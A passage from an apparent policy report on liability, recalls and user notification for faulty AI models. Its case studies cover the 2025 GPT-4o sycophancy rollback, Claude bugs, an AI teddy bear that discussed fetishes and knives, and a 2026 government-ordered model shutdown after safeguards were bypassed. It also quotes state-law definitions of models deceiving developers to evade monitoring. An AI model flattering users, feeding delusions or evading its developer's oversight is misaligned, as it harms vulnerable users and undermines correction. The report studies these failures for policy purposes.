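
Supporters of product liability want courts to treat a provider's design choices like a carmaker's. A court can compare an app without an age check to a safer design with one, without having to judge what the chatbot said in each conversation. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026, also supports this approach on the grounds that the developers of the most capable models are best placed to prevent harm, because they control the models' design, training data and testing. Business customers can test and change much less, but may have signed contracts that leave them with the liability.

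Ramakrishnan would instead develop negligence law, which is based on whether a company took reasonable care. Because negligence does not depend on whether something is a product, it could also cover a company that uses a dangerous model only internally. He also argues that negligence takes better account of a model's benefits to people other than its users, which matters for a technology with so many uses.

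Ramakrishnan argues that courts can decide whether a company was careless by examining its tests, policies and release decisions, just as they can decide whether a driver was careless without understanding his brain. This is his reply to the usual objection that victims cannot prove what went wrong inside a model. He would also let a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved much like a human criminal or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect.

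Victims must also prove that the carelessness caused their injury. If a company skipped a safety test, for example, victims must show that the test would have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks this is so hard to prove that developers should be liable even without negligence. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. In warning cases, many presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. That presumption would help the woman in the dosing example, who would find it very hard to prove how she would have reacted to an email she never received.

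Negligence seems the more promising route for faults that a provider discovers after release, because a court can ask what the provider did once it knew, without first deciding whether an answer is a product. But tort law generally gives little help to people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan would expand liability for economic and emotional harm only where the model's behaviour closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. A model that miscounts days would not meet that test, so the 20 people whose applications an office wrongly refused would still have no claim against the provider.

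### What two proposed laws would add

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would largely settle the dispute in *Garcia* in favour of the injured. It would let injured people and governments sue developers in federal court on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. But the bill relies on lawsuits and has no procedure like a car recall.

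The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote its bill for state legislatures. The bill covers only highly capable general models, including those that customers use as a service, and treats harmful outputs as part of the product. It would apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, even if the developer had released the model earlier. This would avoid the problem in the EU directive, which may leave older models under the old rules.

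| Duty after release | What the model bill provides |
|---|---|
| Warn | A model can be defective if a company knew, or should have known, of a risk and failed to warn business customers and end users adequately |
| Fix or withdraw | A court considers whether the company had processes for timely investigation, updates and withdrawal |
| Keep records | Developers must keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for at least six years |
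| Notify a regulator | None |

Only the duty to keep records applies before anyone sues. Once someone has been harmed, the other provisions help determine whether the model was defective. The warning provision covers only companies in the supply chain and end users, not people whom someone else assesses with the model, such as job applicants or patients.

The record-keeping duty could still be useful. If a developer cannot produce the required records, the court may assume the records would have counted against it. A developer could no longer protect itself by deleting its test results, and the logs it kept might help it find people who had received dangerous answers.

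### Why damages do not replace notice

Tort law can encourage warnings without requiring them, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But, as under the EU directive, victims can also learn from a warning whom to sue.

Suppose a provider discovers that its model gave 10,000 users the wrong dose for a medicine. If the provider says nothing, 100 of them will fall ill, and five will trace the illness to the chatbot and win $50,000 each. The provider pays $250,000. If it emails everyone a warning, only 20 will fall ill, but they will all know the cause, and 15 will win $50,000 each. The provider then pays $750,000, although it has prevented 80 illnesses.

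Punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, could make it more expensive for a provider to stay silent about a danger, but victims would first have to discover that the provider knew about it. Ramakrishnan sees the same problem at the investigation stage, because a company that investigates its products may create evidence that it knew of a danger. He sees no reason to think AI companies are much more selfless than other manufacturers, though he does not assume they care only about money. He also doubts that holding developers liable even when they were not negligent would solve the problem, since it could give them even more reason to avoid evidence that their model caused harm.

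Recall statutes counter the incentive to stay silent about defects by making failure to report them an offence in itself, so the regulator can bring a case even if no owner has been injured.

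## Chatbot faults and the demand that users be told, 2025 to 2026

US recall statutes probably do not cover a standalone chatbot, so its provider usually decides what to tell people about a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several faults, which can be compared with the steps of a recall. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general asked chatbot companies to go further and directly notify users who had received harmful answers.

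### A 2023 plan for dangerous models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described what a provider could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. The plan borrows from how companies respond to cyberattacks, and it works only for models the provider still controls.

Such a provider has more options than a carmaker. It can block particular users, restrict the model to approved customers, cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs or ban high-stakes uses. At the extreme, it can shut the model down and even destroy it. In one of the paper's scenarios, people misuse a model after its provider raises the hourly limit on requests. The provider then lowers the limit again for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services.

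O'Brien and colleagues consider shutdown itself risky, because it can break software that customers have built on the model and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They advise providers to agree in advance with critical customers on a substitute, such as an earlier model or a human operator. They also suggest exceptions in contracts that guarantee continuous service, so that a provider does not feel pressure to put a dangerous model back online.

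Their brief advice on notification is that the provider should first contact customers whose systems affect safety, and that a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough for individual subscribers. They wrote that it was legally unclear what notice developers should have to give, and suggested the CPSC's rules on recall notices as a guide if a model counted as a consumer product. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, so their plan offers little to a user who is still following bad advice a model gave them earlier.

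### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

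Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. It changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It finished about five days after the release began, whereas a carmaker normally has 60 days just to send its recall letters.

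OpenAI was much less thorough in telling users. It had not announced the update, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its first statement about the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on its website on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In it, OpenAI said that it had removed an overly flattering update and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

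Neither statement included advice to reconsider the faulty version's answers or any mention of messaging users individually. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. These announcements would help people judge a new version, but not answers they had already received from an old one.

### Anthropic's fault reports

Anthropic disclosed more about the extent of its faults. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that one of them, a routing fault that began on 5 August, initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.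 About 30 percent of Claude Code users were affected at least once. The fault affected 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

Before publishing these figures, Anthropic had posted several notices on its public status page. On 9 September it gave the dates of two faults and the models affected, and described the first as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). That description was misleading for anyone who used the model heavily. If a fault hits 0.8 percent of requests at random, someone who makes 100 requests has a 55 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. The actual figures, which Anthropic published eight days later, would have been more useful.

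The notice also left business customers to find the bad answers themselves. A company that sent 10,000 requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour would have had about 1,600 affected on average, and would have needed to check all 10,000 to find them. Anthropic could have narrowed the search if it still had records of which server handled each request.

Anthropic had trouble finding the faults itself, so it depended heavily on complaints. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025).

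The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 led to a similar report, though without figures for the share of requests affected. This time, as well as making the repair, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April, which partly made up for a bug that had probably used up their allowances too quickly. The reset did not help them find mistakes in code they had already written with the tool.

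When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, it explained the change in a message inside the program. It could tell each user about a fault the same way.

| Step of a recall | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August to September 2025 | Claude Code, March to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company found the fault | User feedback and monitoring | Mainly user reports | Mainly user reports |
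| Time to repair | About 5 days | 30 days for the routing fault on Anthropic's own service | 47 days from the first change to the last repair |
| Public explanation | Website, 29 April and 2 May | Status page from 9 September, full report on 17 September | Company blog, 23 April |
| Share of requests affected | Not given | Given for the routing fault | Not given |
| Remedy beyond the repair | None mentioned | None mentioned | Usage limits reset |

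None of these accounts mentions a report to a regulator or an outside check of the repair. Both companies deserve credit for publishing so much when they had no clear duty to, but they chose what to disclose and when.

### A talking bear and its supplier

A fault is harder to trace when one company's model runs inside another company's product. On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a report on AI toys. One of them, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, used GPT-4o. According to CP24 (2025), Kumma discussed sexual fetishes with the researchers and explained how to light a match. It also advised them on where to find knives.

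FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and begun a safety audit. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) dates PIRG's statement about OpenAI to 14 November, but an NPR story carried by OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), places the suspension in the following week. The reports do not show whether FoloToy stopped sales before or after losing access, though Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* suggests that losing access may have been part of the reason it stopped.

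The withdrawal lasted less than two weeks. Futurism reports that FoloToy announced on a Monday, apparently 24 November, that it was restarting sales. Three days later the bear was on sale at the same price. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that it now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Futurism found two of OpenAI's newer models among the options on the web portal where customers choose the bear's AI.

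Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) calls the episode a recall, but FoloToy had only stopped selling the toy. OpenAI's suspension probably did more for families who already had the bear, because it could cut off model access for every bear that relied on FoloToy's account. Those bears would then have stopped talking until FoloToy connected them to another model, which it could do without telling anyone.

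PIRG and the press informed the public. None of these reports mentions a message from either company to existing owners. OpenAI would not normally know who the owners were, but FoloToy sold the bear on its own website and ran the portal, so it could probably have reached many of them. Parents needed to know what the bear might have said to their child and which model it was now using.

In December, two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other toymakers to ask what safeguards they had, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The federal product-safety agency was unlikely to act, since its acting chairman later said it did not regulate content.

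### The letter from 42 attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and conversations that sexually exploited children. They also cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update as evidence that developers knew such behaviour could be dangerous.

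The letter has 16 demands, three of which correspond to parts of a recall. The demands include having "well-documented recall procedures" and using them if the companies cannot otherwise stop dangerous outputs. The letter does not explain how to recall a chatbot or what would count as a successful recall. A footnote gives the CPSC's recall checklist as an example, but that checklist is for retrieving physical products from customers and leaves out questions such as which copies of the model to disable and what to do about past answers.

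The attorneys general also asked companies to publish a log of incidents and corrections, with a timeline for responding to them, such as within 24 hours for high-risk outputs. OpenAI might have met that target with GPT-4o, since it changed the system instructions the day it concluded the model was misbehaving, but the release had begun three days earlier. As with the five-day deadline for car defects, a deadline that starts when a company recognises a problem does little to make the company look for problems.

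The third demand is that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. Meeting it would have required more than OpenAI's blog posts or Anthropic's status page. Storyboard18 (2025) likened such notices to those companies send after data breaches, a comparison the attorneys general did not make in their demands.

They defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including one that makes the chatbot seem human. An invented date in a history essay meets that definition. The duty to notify covers only "potentially harmful" outputs, but a provider could not know which outputs qualify without a test of how likely or serious the harm must be.

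The attorneys general argued in the letter that existing state laws require companies to warn users of risks and avoid selling defective products, and that failing to add safeguards might break those laws. They also objected to failures to correct a model after its release. The letter is not a court order and creates no new duties. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) advised businesses that use another company's chatbot, as FoloToy did, that they might be liable too.

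The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. They also requested meetings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The Verge Today reported that Google, Apple, Meta and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from the press. None of the 13 companies appears to have published a written reply, so it is unclear whether any agreed to notify users directly.

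### The state lawsuits of October 2026

The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that William Tong expected his colleagues to "remain active and engaged" in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Five of the eight had signed the December letter.

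The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. The suits rely on state consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

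According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states seek civil penalties, damages, and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates and protect users better. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. The article mentions no demand that OpenAI withdraw a model or notify people who received harmful answers.

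The states could still obtain notices through a settlement or a broad order to improve protections. But such notices might only correct the company's marketing, as with the FTC's orders against Evolv and DoNotPay.

### How far the data-breach comparison holds

Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These laws cover a loss that the victim often cannot see. They don't depend on a sale, so a company may have to notify people who were never its customers, which is more than most recall laws require. But a company that leaks data usually knows what each record contained and whom it concerned, while an AI provider may know who used a faulty model without knowing which answers did harm.

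| | Leaked record | Request sent to the wrong server | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company list who was exposed? | Usually | Yes, if it kept routing records | Yes, for people with accounts |
| Can it pick out the harmful items without examining the content? | Often, from the type of data | No, only those at risk | No |
| What can the recipient do? | Change a password or freeze their credit | Run the request again | Reconsider the advice or ask someone else |
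| Can the notice reach other people who were harmed? | Yes, if the record identifies them | Rarely | Rarely |

The comparison therefore works well for notices about exposure. Without reading any conversations, OpenAI could have shown a short message to everyone who used GPT-4o while the faulty version was running. The message could have given the dates, explained that the model had been too ready to agree, and advised people to get a second opinion before acting on what it told them about their health, money or relationships.

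Notification works less well if the provider has to notify only the users who received a harmful answer. Suppose a faulty model has 100 million conversations and dangerously encourages the user in 10,000 of them. The provider searches for these with a classifier that finds 90 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The provider would correctly notify 9,000 users and send false alarms to about a million others. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, more than half the notices would go to the wrong people.

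A human reviewer could remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading conversations that people had thought were private, some of them about illness, sex or suicide. The notice could also expose someone, for example if a parent or violent partner saw it in an email. A message inside the user's account would be safer, and the provider could let users choose whether to have their past conversations checked. This would miss people who had deleted their accounts or ignored the offer, but it would leave the privacy decision to the user.

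Harmful answers also differ from leaked records because the user has already seen them. A breach notice only has to report the leak, but a notice about a bad answer has to persuade users not to trust something they may have believed for weeks. General warnings do this poorly. The attorneys general also asked for a permanent warning on the screen where people type, but users will soon stop noticing it, and it cannot identify the days when answers were worse than usual.

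#### Do notices change what people do?

Evidence from data breach notices is modestly encouraging. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that state notification laws had reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. In a 2016 RAND survey, 62 percent of people who recalled a recent breach notice had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. Many people will therefore act on a notice if it offers something specific and easy to do. A notice about a chatbot fault could include a button that lists the affected conversations or resubmits the same questions to the repaired model.

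These results do not apply directly to chatbots. Identity theft has many causes besides the breach a victim hears about, and the laws may have worked partly by embarrassing companies into better security. Publicity could have a similar effect on AI providers. But nobody can estimate from breach data how many people would stop following bad medical advice after a notice from a chatbot company.

Too many notices would make each one less effective. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a provider's staff may start to ignore alarms if most are false, and users would probably do the same. If providers had to report every false answer, users would get so many messages that they would miss the one about a wrong dose. It would make more sense to require a notice when a provider finds a common fault that made serious harm more likely, which is close to the test for car recalls.

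#### Users in crisis

A notice could most help people whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged, but it could also seriously harm them. The attorneys general quote one chatbot output that says "They are killing me, it hurts". A user who believed this might take a notice that the company had removed a faulty version as proof that the company had killed someone. An automatic warning that a user seemed delusional could be humiliating or frightening, especially if it was mistaken.

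That is a reason to write notices with clinicians' help and include a way to reach a person, but it does not justify staying silent. The provider could send the same plain message to everyone who had used the version, without suggesting that any particular reader was ill. It should keep individual warnings for cases in which a trained reviewer has found an immediate danger and can offer better help than an email.

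Recalling a model can also hurt people who rely on it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had lost what felt like a friend, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI had rolled back an earlier version of GPT-4o in April for being too eager to please, and part of the model's appeal was its warmth.

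In an earlier case, Luka, one of the companies that received the attorneys general's letter, removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika in February 2023. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that some mourned it. The evidence comes partly from people who chose to post about their distress, so it does not show how common serious harm was, but it does show that a provider cannot assume switching off a model is harmless.

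How much notice a provider gives users before acting should depend on the danger. If a model's agreeable manner is slowly making some users too dependent on it, the provider could announce the model's removal weeks ahead and let them save their conversations. If the model is encouraging people to kill themselves, the provider should stop it at once and explain afterwards. The provider may be able to block the dangerous conversations or switch to an earlier version while keeping the rest of the service running, so that users in distress do not suddenly lose access.

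## The June 2026 model shutdown and US laws on reporting and withdrawal

In December 2025, when 42 attorneys general asked chatbot companies for recall procedures, no federal agency had clear power to take a dangerous chatbot model out of service. Six months later, a Commerce Department order under export law led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The order barred only foreigners from using them, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

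### From launch to restoration

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

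An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing of Amazon's report.

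At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prohibiting it from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

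On 26 June the department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon followed.

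As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and to tell them about significant ways around its safeguards.

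### How the order compares with a recall

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order fits the EU AI Act's definition of a recall, which includes disabling a system already in use, but the procedure had little in common with a US car recall.

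| | Car recall that NHTSA orders | Order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Vehicle safety law | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Stated defect | A described fault that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | A risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |
| Evidence | NHTSA publishes its initial decision | The government published neither the order nor its evidence |
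| Notice to customers | Letters to owners | Left to Anthropic, which posted notices online within hours |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | A new filter, and refunds for some customers who cancelled |
| Appeal | Objections before the order, and a court challenge after it | No hearing beforehand, and very limited court review |

The legal basis was doubtful because people use a hosted model remotely. Export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such a model normally stay on servers in the United States, and foreign customers get only access to what it can do. Specialists told Reuters that export regulations do not control remote access. The government could reply that giving a foreigner access is like teaching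 them a controlled technology, which can count as an export even inside the United States. Recall law is also hard to apply to hosted models, because customers get access to the model rather than a copy of it.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

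Anthropic also had fewer ways to object than a carmaker would. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still try to argue in court that an order exceeds the department's powers or violates the Constitution, but a court case could take far longer than 19 days.

A restriction by nationality would also be a strange way to deal with a product defect, since American criminals can also exploit a weak safeguard to use a model for hacking. The order makes more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, which is how Lutnick presented it. The repair made before the model returned was a new filter that applied to users of every nationality.

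### The government's reasons and its critics

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and he apparently did not explain what about these two models created the risk. The official who spoke to Axios said the government also needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own security.

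Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he again cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a technology reaching people the controls are supposed to exclude.

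Anthropic objected on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from competitors, could do what Amazon's report described. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make its safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models over weaknesses like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

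If those tests are right, the shutdown did little for security, since an attacker could have used another model. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic is also the one reporting CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. A published finding would have let outsiders compare the two accounts.

Anthropic does not oppose shutdown orders in principle. It wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of models by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The only federal process at the time was a voluntary one that President Trump had created by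 executive order on 2 June.

Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Firefox maker Mozilla, makes a similar argument about procedure in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He accepts that the danger may be real, but calls for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness, while Anthropic described it as trivial. Krikorian notes that no public information showed who was right.

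More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the shutdown took a tool away from defenders without removing the danger. As an example of what defenders could lose, Krikorian cites Firefox's developers, who had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 bugs, which they fixed in a single release.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who was less sympathetic to Anthropic and thought it had invited the order by advertising its models as dangerous. That advertising helps explain why officials were alarmed, but a company's warnings about a model are no substitute for evidence of a particular fault. Companies could also give fewer warnings if governments treated them as grounds for a shutdown.

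Even if an emergency leaves no time for a hearing first, the government can still state its findings, as California's DMV did when it immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Congress could allow an immediate shutdown on the condition that the government states its findings, and require a hearing within days.

A statute would also need a test for when a weak safeguard counts as a defect. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it allows, how much work an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. The scale is voluntary, and the companies writing it would be among those rated under it. But under the first criterion, a regulator would have had to decide the main dispute about Fable 5, which was whether other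 models already offered the same help.

### What customers lost

Customers got almost no warning. Anthropic announced the suspension in one line on its status page, with a link to its statement, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). In the statement, Anthropic explained what had happened and apologised, but could not say when the models would return.

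They could still use Anthropic's older models, so most had lower-quality service rather than none. O'Brien and colleagues had advised providers to arrange this kind of substitute before shutting down a model. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning that European hospitals, energy providers and banks could suffer, but gives no example of one that did.

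Citing Forbes, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026) that some users received the offer by email while others had to ask for it, and that some who had paid $220 could recover only half.

The refund was only for subscribers who cancelled. A subscriber who had upgraded for the model and kept paying during the 19 days without it apparently got nothing for that time. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a consumer in her position could in principle ask for a lower price without cancelling. Business customers may have had no claim, since service guarantees typically do not cover a government-ordered shutdown, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

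In July Anthropic gave some subscribers a one-time credit, worth $100 according to Sood's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) presents it as a way to ease the move to paying separately for Fable 5, not as compensation for the shutdown. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* noted that the company's first plan for the return would have given subscribers fewer included days than it originally offered. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July and then to 19 July.

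The restored model was also more restricted. The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. *Fable's return and fallout* reports complaints about blocked biology questions. A car owner would object to a recall repair that made the car slower. Anthropic did at least notify users when the filter blocked a request.

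### State reporting laws

Two state laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Colorado instead requires developers of decision-making software to inform the businesses that use it.

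| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | An important update, or a change in a system's intended use, limitations or safeguards |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "A reasonable time" |
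| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Deployers |
| Must users or affected persons hear of the fault? | No | No | No, but people who get an adverse decision must hear that software influenced it |

California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and both set a very high threshold. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the term covers four kinds of event:

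- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control.

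Ordinary faults therefore fall outside these laws even if they do great harm. If a chatbot told 10,000 people to take the wrong dose of a medicine and 60 of them died, the provider would not have to report the deaths to either state. The number of deaths would be high enough, but a wrong dose is not on the list, and nobody would have lost control of the model. Anthropic would not have had to report the weakness in Fable 5 either, because it had caused no known harm and did not involve the model deceiving Anthropic. The promises Anthropic made to get the controls lifted are broader than either state's reporting law.

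New York's duty to report also begins earlier. California's applies only once an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), while New York's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has happened. So a developer in New York cannot wait for its engineers to finish an inquiry before reporting.

The reports go to officials, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. The states publish only anonymised summaries, and New York's will begin in 2028. New York can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act gives injured people no right to sue. Members of the public can also report incidents, but a user would first have to find out that one had happened.

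#### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have come closest to a recall notice. It would have required developers to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering that their high-risk system had probably caused discrimination. The duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law's start date (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado hits reset*, 2026). The new law does not require anyone to notify the attorney general of discrimination.

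Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell deployers about material updates. These include changes to a model or its default settings that the developer knows, or should know, are likely to affect its results in a way that matters for its intended use. A bug fix counts if it has that effect. The developer can use public release notes, but only if it also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Direct notice is better than a changelog that customers have to find for themselves.

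The law covers software that influences important decisions about jobs, credit, housing, health care and similar matters. It usually does not cover general chatbots if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms forbid that use. A company that supplies a general model may also be exempt from the duty if it did not offer the model for such decisions or did not know that somebody had built it into such a system.

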